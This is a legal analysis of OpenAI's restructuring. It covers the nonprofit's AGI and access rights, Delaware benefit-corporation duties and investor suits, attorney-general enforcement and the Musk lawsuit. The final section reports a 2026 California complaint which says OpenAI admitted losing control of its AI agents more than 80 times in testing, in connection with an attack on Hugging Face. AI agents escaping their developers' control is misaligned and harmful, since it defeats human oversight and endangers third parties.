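OpenAI and Microsoft probably chose 2030 and 2032 because nobody can hasten or delay a date, and companies that want to plan their finances can accept an arbitrary deadline. A date is a bad way to set when a nonprofit's rights over AGI begin, because AGI could come years earlier. It is more useful for limiting another party's rights. When Microsoft's licence ends after 2032, OpenAI Group, whose directors the Foundation appoints, will have more freedom to decide who gets its new models.

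A nonprofit is probably best off with rights that need no trigger, like the safety committee's. If it has to accept a trigger, a decision by its own board, with a quick appeal to a panel, seems better than a profit target or a test score, as long as enough of the board is independent of the company.

OpenAI's leaders now use the term AGI more freely. In June 2026 Altman set a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). In an August interview that Not For Private Gain cites, he predicted that OpenAI would build something he would call AGI before 2027, at least for internal use. Under the original Microsoft agreement, such a remark would have raised the question of whether Microsoft was about to lose its access. Such a remark now has no effect on the licence or the payments and gives the Foundation no new power.

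### Free access to research and models

Of the four rights, the Foundation most clearly kept access. Under paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what research, models and staff it reasonably needs, and the Foundation gets them free of charge. OpenAI Group must set out these terms in a Support and Services Agreement with the Foundation.

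The Foundation's right to free access doesn't depend on AGI being achieved and has no end date, and the company can't terminate the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation's vetoes last only while it holds Class N stock, but paragraph 13 doesn't put that condition on free access, so the Foundation could apparently give up control of the company and keep its access.

Suppose the Foundation's life sciences team wants to use an unreleased model for a year of drug research, and OpenAI Group offers a tenth of the computing power the team asked for. The Foundation's board can decide that the team needs the full amount. The only limit the memorandum sets is reasonableness. If AGI is as productive as OpenAI expects, free use of it could be worth more than the Foundation's grants, which the Foundation planned in March 2026 to increase to at least $1 billion over the following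 year.

But the team would have no authority to decide who else uses the model or what they pay. Access arrangements must also preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, so the Foundation presumably couldn't publish the weights or give them to another laboratory.

The Foundation could also use its access for oversight, for example by asking for engineers to test an internal system that managers insist is not AGI, or not dangerous. There is little sign that it has. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, because the services agreement is not public and the Foundation has no chief executive and no visible staff for overseeing the company.

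That is weak evidence that OpenAI Group has refused anything. The company has to supply only what the Foundation reasonably requires, and the Foundation may not have asked for oversight staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the ones it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI first. The Charter leaves the details for later but suggests that a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's stated worry was that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

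The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as a condition of the restructuring. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". Not for Private Gain welcomed the adoption but pointed out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, and says that the Charter "describes the principles the PBC will use". An attorney general could argue from this wording that the company has to follow those principles, but the only explicit duty is to publish the Charter.

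In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of principles that, as Euronews (2026) noticed, left out the promise. In the same document, OpenAI says it will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". As of September, the Charter on its website still contained the promise. OpenAI could hardly remove it without breaking the agreement with California, but has given little indication of whether it still intends to keep it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in its first mission report what it has done to prepare.

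Even a sincere board would find the promise hard to apply. Suppose most experts give a rival with a good safety record a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's directors might put the chance at 45%. Or they might accept the 60% but conclude that OpenAI would get there first, in which case the promise wouldn't apply. Altman's prediction of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 would make that conclusion easy to justify. The Charter names nobody outside OpenAI who could overrule the board.

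The promise also seems to assume one leading project. If OpenAI is one of four companies close to AGI, it could withdraw in favor of the safest of the others, which would still be racing the other two. OpenAI might do more good by sharing safety research with all three, but the Charter doesn't say whether that would count as assisting.

### Whether the Foundation should have kept AGI

Not for Private Gain calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss". In its view, governing AGI for everyone's benefit was a central part of the charity's purpose, and OpenAI set up a business in 2019 solely to fund that purpose. The public used to have exclusive control of the technology through the charity, but no longer does. Whitmer, one of the group's leaders, has called the outcome a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

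The group concedes that the old right might be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. Investors would be buying shares in a company that could lose its best product once it built AGI. Microsoft accepted a similar risk in 2019, when AGI seemed distant, and then spent years negotiating its way out.

OpenAI argues that exclusive control matters less, and may even be dangerous, when several companies are likely to build AGI. Altman had already used the prospect of "many great AGI companies" to justify removing the profit caps. In an April 2026 blog post that Euronews quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

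That is a fair objection to giving one small board permanent, sole control of AGI. It is a weaker objection to the right the Foundation had, because a nonprofit that governs AGI can choose to share it. Without that right, OpenAI Group's directors decide whether to share it, and they have to weigh shareholders' interests except on safety matters. They have already given Microsoft a licence through 2032.

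The disagreement depends mostly on how far ahead OpenAI might get. If competitors sold equally capable systems within a few months, the Foundation would achieve little by keeping OpenAI's off the market. If OpenAI reached AGI a year or more before anyone else, the right to decide what happened next could be worth more than the Foundation's shares. OpenAI may be correct that such a lead is unlikely, but the Foundation had given up almost nothing by holding the right, and a charity created to make sure that AGI goes well had more reason than an ordinary shareholder to keep it for the unlikely case.

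## Limiting investor suits over profit not maximised

OpenAI Group's directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests in every decision except those about safety and security. An investor who thinks they gave profit too little weight can sue them. Even an unsuccessful suit can take years, and the threat of one might make directors less willing to do what the Foundation wants.

### What ordinary companies owe their shareholders

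The most famous American case on this question is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Although the company had plenty of cash, Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to cut car prices and expand production. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. The court wrote that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to stop the expansion, because judges "are not business experts".

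Delaware's best-known equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned 28% of craigslist, a classified advertising site whose two controlling shareholders wanted to keep nearly all listings free. They adopted a "poison pill", which would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, and defended it as a way to protect craigslist's culture of community service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the pill down and held that directors who choose to run a for-profit corporation have a duty "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

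Shareholders still rarely win such cases, because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith and on adequate information. Unless a shareholder can show otherwise, a judge will uphold any decision that has some rational business purpose. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit against the owner of the Chicago Cubs, who refused to install lights for night baseball. The shareholder said the owner cared more about the neighborhood than about ticket sales, but the court noted that a declining neighborhood might also hurt ticket sales.

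An ordinary AI company could defend a safety delay in much the same way, since releasing a dangerous model might bring lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation. The duty to seek profit therefore limits what directors can admit about their motives more than what they can do. Ford and the craigslist owners got into legal trouble partly because they were open about having other aims. A nonprofit would want its company's directors to be able to say honestly that they gave up profit for the mission.

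### The donation warning

Before October 2025, OpenAI's business was an LLC. Delaware law lets an LLC agreement change or remove almost all fiduciary duties, but not the basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. OpenAI used this freedom to put its mission ahead of profit in its operating agreement, and it advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Chan Loui writes in ProMarket that the company could also put all its cash back into research and pay investors nothing.

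The warning that investors should think of their money as a donation probably gave OpenAI less legal protection than the clause that put the mission first. That clause removed the duty that an investor would have accused OpenAI of breaching. The warning didn't take away the investor's right to sue, but it made it hard to claim to have expected OpenAI to put anything else first.

Investors may have come close to testing these terms. Not for Private Gain cites a November 2023 Reuters report that some were considering suing the board for firing Altman, but no such suit is known to have followed. The terms did not deter many investors. Chan Loui says OpenAI raised more than $20 billion under them.

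A corporation can't copy this arrangement in full, because Delaware doesn't let a certificate of incorporation remove directors' fiduciary duties altogether. When OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, it gave up this protection and came under Delaware's rules for such companies.

### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit against other interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director who delays a product for the public's sake is therefore acting in line with this duty, even if shareholders would have preferred the profit.

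Section 365(b) adds a safe harbor. A director's balancing decision satisfies their duties to shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The director doesn't have to show that the balance was right, or even that most people would have agreed with it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery became the first court to apply this safe harbor on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two funds that already held about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In return, they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a little over $2 each, compared with the $15.50 a share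 that investors had paid in 2021. That would raise the funds' stake to almost 85%.

MPower's chief executive and its lawyer recommended a shareholder vote. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object to the financing and demand a vote, but the company never held one. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers for a few weeks and approved the financing. Investors with nearly 30% of the stock then sued the committee, alleging that it had not searched properly.

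The judge, Cook (2026), dismissed the suit, holding that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price doesn't apply to a PBC's directors because the law requires them to consider more than price. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, since the safe harbor settled the case either way. The investors had conceded that the committee was independent and had attacked only its search for other offers. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) concludes that section 365(b) works as a business judgment rule written into statute.

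The ruling helps a nonprofit that wants its company's directors to feel safe from investor suits. The investors in MPower had lost most of their ownership at a very low price, over the objections of a majority, and still could not get past the first stage of a lawsuit. The ruling also supports Dorff's earlier suggestion that a PBC's board might turn down a high bid from a buyer who would abandon the mission.

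But the MPower committee was trying to keep the company in business, and nobody accused it of sacrificing profit to help students. A board that gives up billions of dollars for safety would be a harder case. The decision also comes from a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

### How much stock an investor needs

Under section 367, plaintiffs suing over the balance must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Delaware's latest amendments, in force since August 1, 2026, did not change these rules. They changed only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

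| Value of the company | Stock needed before a listing | Stock needed after a listing |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $500 billion (OpenAI, October 2025) | $10 billion | $2 million |
| $852 billion (OpenAI, March 2026) | $17 billion | $2 million |

The threshold is therefore a serious barrier only at large private companies. At a valuation of $500 billion, an OpenAI employee with $5 million of stock would have needed about 2,000 colleagues with the same amount to bring a suit. Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough to sue alone, but both have business with OpenAI that a lawsuit could damage.

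A stock market listing would cut the required shareholding from billions of dollars to $2 million, or 0.0004% of a $500 billion company. Thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could meet that alone, and twenty people with $100,000 each could meet it together. The Foundation's appointees would lose most of their protection under section 367 just as OpenAI Group acquired many shareholders who had never negotiated with the Foundation.

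The threshold also applies only to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", so an investor who sues a director for fraud or self-dealing doesn't need to hold 2%.

Such an investor faces other obstacles, though. When a bad decision lowers the value of the whole company, the claim normally belongs to the company. A shareholder can bring it on the company's behalf only after asking the board to sue, or after showing that too many directors are compromised for the board to consider the request fairly. Any damages also go to the company, so a shareholder with 3% of the stock benefits from only 3% of the money. Section 367 leaves these requirements in place.

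### Limits on damages and promises not to sue

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, which lawyers call exculpation. The legislature added it in 1986, after the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in selling the company too quickly. A company must put the protection in its certificate of incorporation, and most large Delaware companies do.

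Exculpation doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate lawbreaking or improper personal gain. It also limits only money damages, so a court can still order directors to do something or stop doing it. Since 2022 a certificate has been able to protect senior officers too, but not from suits brought by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf.

At an ordinary company, a shareholder might avoid exculpation by arguing that directors who knowingly sacrificed profit had acted in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a PBC director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation unless the director had a conflict of interest, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. A company's certificate can reverse that rule, which would expose its directors to damages. *Delaware Court of Chancery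 Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that the *Drakes Landing* judge suggested exculpation would protect MPower's committee but did not have to decide the question.

A company can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue. *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023) is the leading Delaware case on the limits of such promises. Venture capital funds that invested in Fugue, a software start-up, had agreed not to sue over a future sale of the company that met certain conditions. They later accused Fugue's directors of letting insiders buy cheap shares shortly before a sale. Laster, the judge who wrote the Moelis opinion the following year, ruled that the promise was generally valid because it covered a specific kind of transaction and the funds were experienced investors who knew what they were signing.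 But it could not protect directors who had intentionally harmed the funds, so the claims of bad faith went ahead.

By that reasoning, an investor's promise to OpenAI Group not to sue over a delay that the safety committee required in good faith would be specific enough to have a good chance in court, but a promise not to sue over anything done for the mission would probably be too broad. OpenAI is not known to have asked investors for either. Such a promise would bind only those who signed it, so it would be of little use after a listing, when most shareholders buy stock from strangers through a broker.

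### Directors who may consider only the mission

Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is stricter than Section 365, which lets directors put the mission ahead of profit in a particular case but does not require them to disregard profit. Not for Private Gain calls the clause a "critical foundational requirement".

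It isn't certain that a certificate can limit these suits, because section 365(a) requires directors to balance competing interests and a certificate can't contradict state law. Whitmer, who stressed that he was not a corporate lawyer, told 80,000 Hours in May 2025 that "there would have to be some balancing" whatever the certificate contained. He hoped for "a really heavy thumb on the scale" in favor of the mission and warned that shareholders could challenge anything OpenAI wrote.

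An investor would have a good statutory argument against the clause. Under section 361, the rules for PBCs prevail wherever they differ from the rest of Delaware's corporation law. Section 365(c) expressly lets a certificate change the PBC rule on exculpation, but section 365(a), which requires balancing, contains no similar permission. That suggests the legislature did not intend to let companies opt out of balancing.

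OpenAI Group would rely on the exception that section 141(a) makes for a company's certificate, and the memorandum cites that section. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Meta, the Delaware Court of Chancery listed "direct fiduciary tailoring" under section 141(a) among the ways a company might depart from the usual duties. But Meta is not a PBC, so the court did not have to reconcile such a change with a balancing requirement.

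OpenAI Group could also argue that the clause itself balances the competing interests. The statute doesn't require directors to give every interest some weight in every decision. The board gives investors' interests full weight when it sets prices, plans products or builds data centers, and in exchange gives them none when it decides whether a model is safe enough.

The investor has the better argument on the wording, but a court might be reluctant to strike down a clause that two attorneys general required and every shareholder could read. The court could also interpret the clause as giving the mission priority without banning all consideration of shareholders.

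Losing the clause would hurt the mission more than it would help investors. The safe harbor in section 365(b) would still protect directors who delayed a model for safety reasons, but directors who wanted to release it could again cite the revenue as a legitimate reason.

### Where safety ends and ordinary business begins

The clause, if valid, applies the mission-only rule to all actions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to board decisions "with respect to such matters". The committee can therefore probably act on a disputed issue to bring it under that rule. When the committee hasn't acted, the board has to decide for itself which duty it is under.

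| Decision by OpenAI Group's board | Rule that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Delaying a model that gives useful help with biological weapons | Mission only |
| Paying for better protection against the theft of model weights | Mission only |
| Raising the price of a ChatGPT subscription | Balance |
| Lobbying against a state AI safety law | Balance, though the Foundation could object |
| Moving computing power from safety tests to a new product | Disputed |

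Not for Private Gain criticises the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The Foundation could argue that a law on safety testing is a "safety and security issue related to the OpenAI enterprise". OpenAI Group could reply that the memorandum is about how the company handles its own models, and that its views on legislation are ordinary business.

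Decisions about resources are harder still. The attorneys general can't have meant the clause to cover the whole budget, since they left the duty to balance in place for everything else. But a broad enough reading would cover it, because money and computing time spent on a product are unavailable for safety work. A sensible test might be whether a decision's main effect is to change the risk from a model. Under that test, the clause would cover cutting the safety team in half but not opening an office in Tokyo.

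The clause also doesn't require caution. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that releasing a model sooner serves it. A director who accepts the argument OpenAI's lawyers make about falling behind companies with no charitable mission can favor a quick release for much the same reasons as an investor, without considering shareholders' interests.

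### The worry about suits, and Chan Loui's reply

Before the terms of the restructuring became public, critics worried that investors would sue directors who followed the Foundation's wishes. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Chan Loui whether this was realistic. In his scenario, the Foundation presses the company to pursue the mission and forgo significant profits, and investors then complain that the directors are no longer balancing the two.

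She answered that investors had accepted limits before and could do so again if the company made the terms clear from the start. The lawyers would need to spell out "what rights that investors don't have". An investor who buys shares in a company with a public mission-only clause can't easily claim that the clause wronged them.

Her reply is persuasive on fairness, and it fits the Fugue case, where Laster held sophisticated investors to most of what they had signed. It is less persuasive on the law. If the statute doesn't allow a certificate to displace balancing, the clause is invalid even if shareholders knew about it when they bought their shares.

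Since *Drakes Landing*, directors also have less need to rely on investors' consent. Those who worried about lawsuits assumed that a court would examine the balance directors strike, but Cook's ruling suggests that it usually won't.

### A six-month delay

Suppose OpenAI Group is still private and worth $850 billion. Tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the safety committee requires six more months of work. The company had expected $15 billion in revenue from the model over that period. OpenAI Group loses many customers to a competitor, and its value falls to $820 billion. A fund with 3% of the shares has lost $900 million and sues the directors.

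| Protection | Effect on the fund's suit |
|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Protects informed directors without conflicts, as it would at any Delaware company |
| Mission-first LLC agreement and donation warning | Would have left the fund with almost no claim, but no longer apply |
| Section 365 | Treats the directors as having done their duty if they were informed and disinterested |
| Section 367 | Doesn't stop this fund, but would stop one with 1% acting alone |
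| Exculpation | Protects directors in good faith from damages, even if they were careless |
| Promise not to sue | Could end the suit, if the fund had signed one that covered safety delays |
| Mission-only clause | Required the directors to ignore the $30 billion loss |

The fund would almost certainly lose. The directors could also point out that OpenAI Group has a contract giving the committee an approval right, and that launching the model without its approval would have breached that contract.

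The fund might then sue the Foundation, which has the right to elect most of the company's board. Since 2025, Delaware law has treated anyone with that right as a controlling shareholder, and controlling shareholders owe some duties to the others. The safe harbor in section 365(b) protects only directors. Delaware law separately protects controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The fund would therefore have to argue that a charity acts disloyally when it pursues its mission at other shareholders' expense. That would be difficult, because the Foundation took no money from anyone and lost more on its own shares than the fund did.

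The fund's chances would improve if a director held a large stake in the competitor that gained from the delay. That director's decision would not be disinterested, and neither the safe harbor nor exculpation would reliably protect the director. Not For Private Gain warns that most of OpenAI's directors have business ties to the company or interests in the AI sector, so a plaintiff would have something to investigate. Under section 365(c), however, owning OpenAI stock is not normally enough by itself to give a director a conflict.

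If the directors approved the delay without reading the test results, their decision was not informed. The fund could then overcome the safe harbor, but exculpation would still bar damages for carelessness alone.

The strongest claim might be for securities fraud, which doesn't depend on balancing. Suppose Altman told investors in March that the model would launch in April, although he knew the committee had already required a delay. Investors who bought shares because of that statement could sue. Federal law forbids misleading investors about important facts, whatever a company's mission is, and investors can't waive that protection in advance. After a listing, buyers could also sue over false statements in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

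This gives OpenAI a reason to be open about the safety committee's work. A listed company that kept a required delay secret while promoting the launch would take a serious legal risk. Investors have much less to complain about if they know that the committee can stop any release and are told promptly when it does.

Contract claims also survive. If the delay broke a promise in Microsoft's licence, Microsoft could sue as a customer, and none of the protections for directors would help OpenAI Group against that claim.

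### Directors who neglect the mission

The law gives directors who put profit ahead of safety similar protection to those who do the reverse. Suppose the board had released the virus-capable model on time after a careful presentation about the revenue at stake. At an ordinary PBC, section 365(b) would protect that decision as long as the directors were informed and disinterested and the choice was not absurd. People endangered by the model could not sue for breach of the public benefit, because under the same subsection directors owe them no duty on that account.

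Not For Private Gain (2025) found no reported case enforcing a PBC's mission. *Drakes Landing* is not such a case, because the plaintiffs were investors complaining about money, and no later one appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

A paper described on LexBlog argues that the legal protections for PBC directors are a particular problem at OpenAI. Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so the protections were meant for directors who do not maximise profit. OpenAI already had a public purpose and became a PBC to make room for profit, which means the protections now shield directors who stray from its mission. The paper adds that exculpation covers the decisions that most need scrutiny, and that a vague mission and a legitimate profit motive together leave courts no standard for judging the directors.

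This seems right for most of OpenAI Group's business. On safety, however, the mission-only clause gives courts a standard to apply. If minutes showed that directors had released a model early to meet a revenue target, a shareholder could accuse them of violating the certificate. The safe harbor covers decisions that involve balancing, and OpenAI Group could hardly claim it where its own certificate forbids balancing. A deliberate violation might also count as bad faith, which exculpation doesn't cover. The 2% threshold might not apply either, because the suit would enforce the certificate rather than the duty to balance. No court has considered any of these arguments.

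OpenAI Group could have strengthened the duty by using section 365(c), which lets a certificate treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith. That would expose directors to damages for neglecting the public benefit. The memorandum doesn't require such a provision. Asking for one would have been risky, since investors could also have used it against directors who neglected profit.

Winning a lawsuit might not help much. Whitmer pointed out that such cases can take years and usually begin after the harm has happened. A court can't recall a model whose weights are already public. The rules on shareholder suits are useful to a nonprofit mainly because they let careful directors act without fear of being sued. To stop careless directors, the nonprofit needs the power to block a release or replace the board.

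## Who can enforce the rights, and whether the board can use them

The Foundation has both powers, but they have no effect unless its board uses them. If the board fails to, very few people can take the matter to court.

### Why the public usually can't sue

Being a beneficiary of the Foundation doesn't give someone the right to enforce its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so if any of them could sue, a competitor or an angry customer might keep the charity in court for years.

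California loosened this rule slightly in 1964. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, some of a medical college's trustees sued the others to stop them from giving up osteopathy, the kind of medicine the college existed to teach. The California Supreme Court let them sue, reasoning that the attorney general can't realistically police every charity alone, and that trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. But it still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public.

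Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who can sue over charitable assets that a nonprofit corporation holds. They include the nonprofit's officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general, who can also authorize someone else to sue. So a single Foundation director who thought the others were neglecting the mission could probably sue them in California, and would know far more about the company than an outsider would.

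OpenAI might object that Delaware law governs a dispute inside a Delaware nonprofit. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers set aside the questions of which state's law applied and how far the California attorney general's authority extended, and nobody has settled either question since.

Everyone else can only petition the attorneys general, as critics did before the restructuring. An attorney general doesn't have to act on a petition.

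### A contract in California and a statement in Delaware

An attorney general can't manage OpenAI, but can ask a judge to make the Foundation's directors do their duty. Not for Private Gain gives two examples of how they might fail to do it. The directors might keep people on OpenAI Group's board who undermine the mission, or the Foundation's safety committee, the SSC, might allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

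Both cases would be hard to win because courts usually defer to charity directors much as they do to company directors. An attorney general would need evidence of a conflict of interest or serious neglect, not just a bad outcome.

The state agreements make some cases easier, because a broken promise is simpler to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty. For example, a judge can check whether OpenAI has published a report without assessing how committed its directors are to benefiting humanity.

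The California Attorney General's memorandum is a contract signed by both sides. Both agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the contract alone. It sets no penalties, so the attorney general's natural remedy would be a court order to comply.

The contract is between the attorney general and the Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, although many of the promises concern what the company will do. If the company broke a promise, the attorney general might have to sue the Foundation for failing to make the company keep it. He could also argue that the Foundation was promising on behalf of its subsidiaries, since the memorandum uses "OpenAI" for all of them together.

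Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection to the restructuring, conditional on a similar list of commitments. If OpenAI broke one, she could object again and sue under charity law. But investors have since put $122 billion into OpenAI Group, so a judge would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring. She could more easily get a narrower order, such as one requiring the Foundation to keep a particular commitment.

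OpenAI can't seriously dispute Jennings's authority over a Delaware charity, which gives her one advantage over her California colleague. Soon after the restructuring, she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also kept the option of renewing his original objection, because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence emerging in court, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). To use the condition on his promise, he would have to show that OpenAI had withheld something that mattered to his review, and he may already have known about evidence that was new to the public.

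### Notice, experts and meetings

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it gives up control or its Class N rights, before the company's mission is changed, and before either organization moves its headquarters out of California. He can't veto any of these, so the notice is useful only if it gives him time to go to court.

The memorandum therefore has rules to stop OpenAI from using up the time allowed for a response. A notice must contain all the material facts to count. One that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day.

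Suppose the Foundation plans to sell its Class N stock and sends a notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027. The 21 days start on Monday, March 8, so the Foundation can agree to the sale on March 29. But if the notice leaves out a side payment to a director, and the Foundation reveals it only on March 22, the 21 days restart and run until April 12.

Three weeks is very little time to value a controlling stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The attorney general can hire outside experts to help, and the Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. This matters because investment bankers are expensive and a state office has a limited budget. But the Foundation pays only for reviews of deals that require notice, so California would have to pay for an expert to examine OpenAI's safety testing.

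Releasing a model doesn't require notice either. Under the memorandum, the attorney general's office gets information about safety mostly through meetings. OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must agree on an agenda in advance and provide timely information about its operations. The memorandum doesn't require the SSC's members to attend, although they probably know the most about whether the Foundation is using its veto.

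Delaware's statement has corresponding terms on notice, meetings and experts. Not For Private Gain presumes the meetings are taking place but notes that no information about how often they happen or what they cover is public.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk made the most serious private attempt to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He had donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claiming that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that the defendants had broken both promises.

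A gift to a charity can create a charitable trust only if it is made for a specific purpose, and the recipient must then use the money for that purpose. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because whether Musk had created a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Speaking to Fortune (2025), law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari compared donors to parents, who can't control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

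In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk could not sue because he had not made the cash donations himself. He had given mostly through donor-advised funds, accounts that companies such as Fidelity run for people who want to give to charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and recommends where the money should go, but no longer owns it. OpenAI also argued that a donor has no special interest in how a charity uses a gift.

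Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue UCLA over how it used money given for a professorship. She also thought that if donors lost their rights by giving through an intermediary, only the attorney general could enforce many charitable gifts. She left the jury to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

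The case brought out documents that no public oversight had revealed. In November 2017, soon after assuring Musk that he supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If it became a for-profit company three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". In early 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that were partly intended to remove the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI announced a plan to do this almost three years later.

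Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the Foundation. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously decided that he had sued too late. The legal limit for the main claim was three years, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk filed in August 2024, so the main claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019, and Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms in 2018. Musk said OpenAI had changed gradually and that he didn't understand how much until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Daily Journal reports that the judge had twice left this dispute to the jury. The jury also found for Microsoft because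 of the time limit.

The verdict was advisory (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the result set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December.

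The verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke a promise, because jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026).

Only the January order is useful on who may sue. It supports the right of donors to sue if they gave for a specific purpose, even through an intermediary. But it is one trial judge's decision, which other judges don't have to follow, and OpenAI could dispute it again on appeal. It also helps very few people, because OpenAI raised only about $137 million in donations, over a quarter of it from Musk, and most donors probably kept no record of any conditions. A donor who did keep a record might argue that the 2025 restructuring was a new breach with a new time limit for suing. OpenAI would reply that the supposed breach began in 2019.

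The case also shows why private suits are a poor substitute for enforcement by an attorney general. A charity can move away from its purpose in small steps, and a donor who waits to see whether they add up to something serious may sue too late.

The verdict does not clear OpenAI with the states either, because it depended on what Musk knew and when. Conversely, in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" by making a deal. The memorandum supports him to the extent that it expressly leaves rights in other litigation unaffected.

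### California sues the Foundation and the company

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that the models were under control. The attorney general also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

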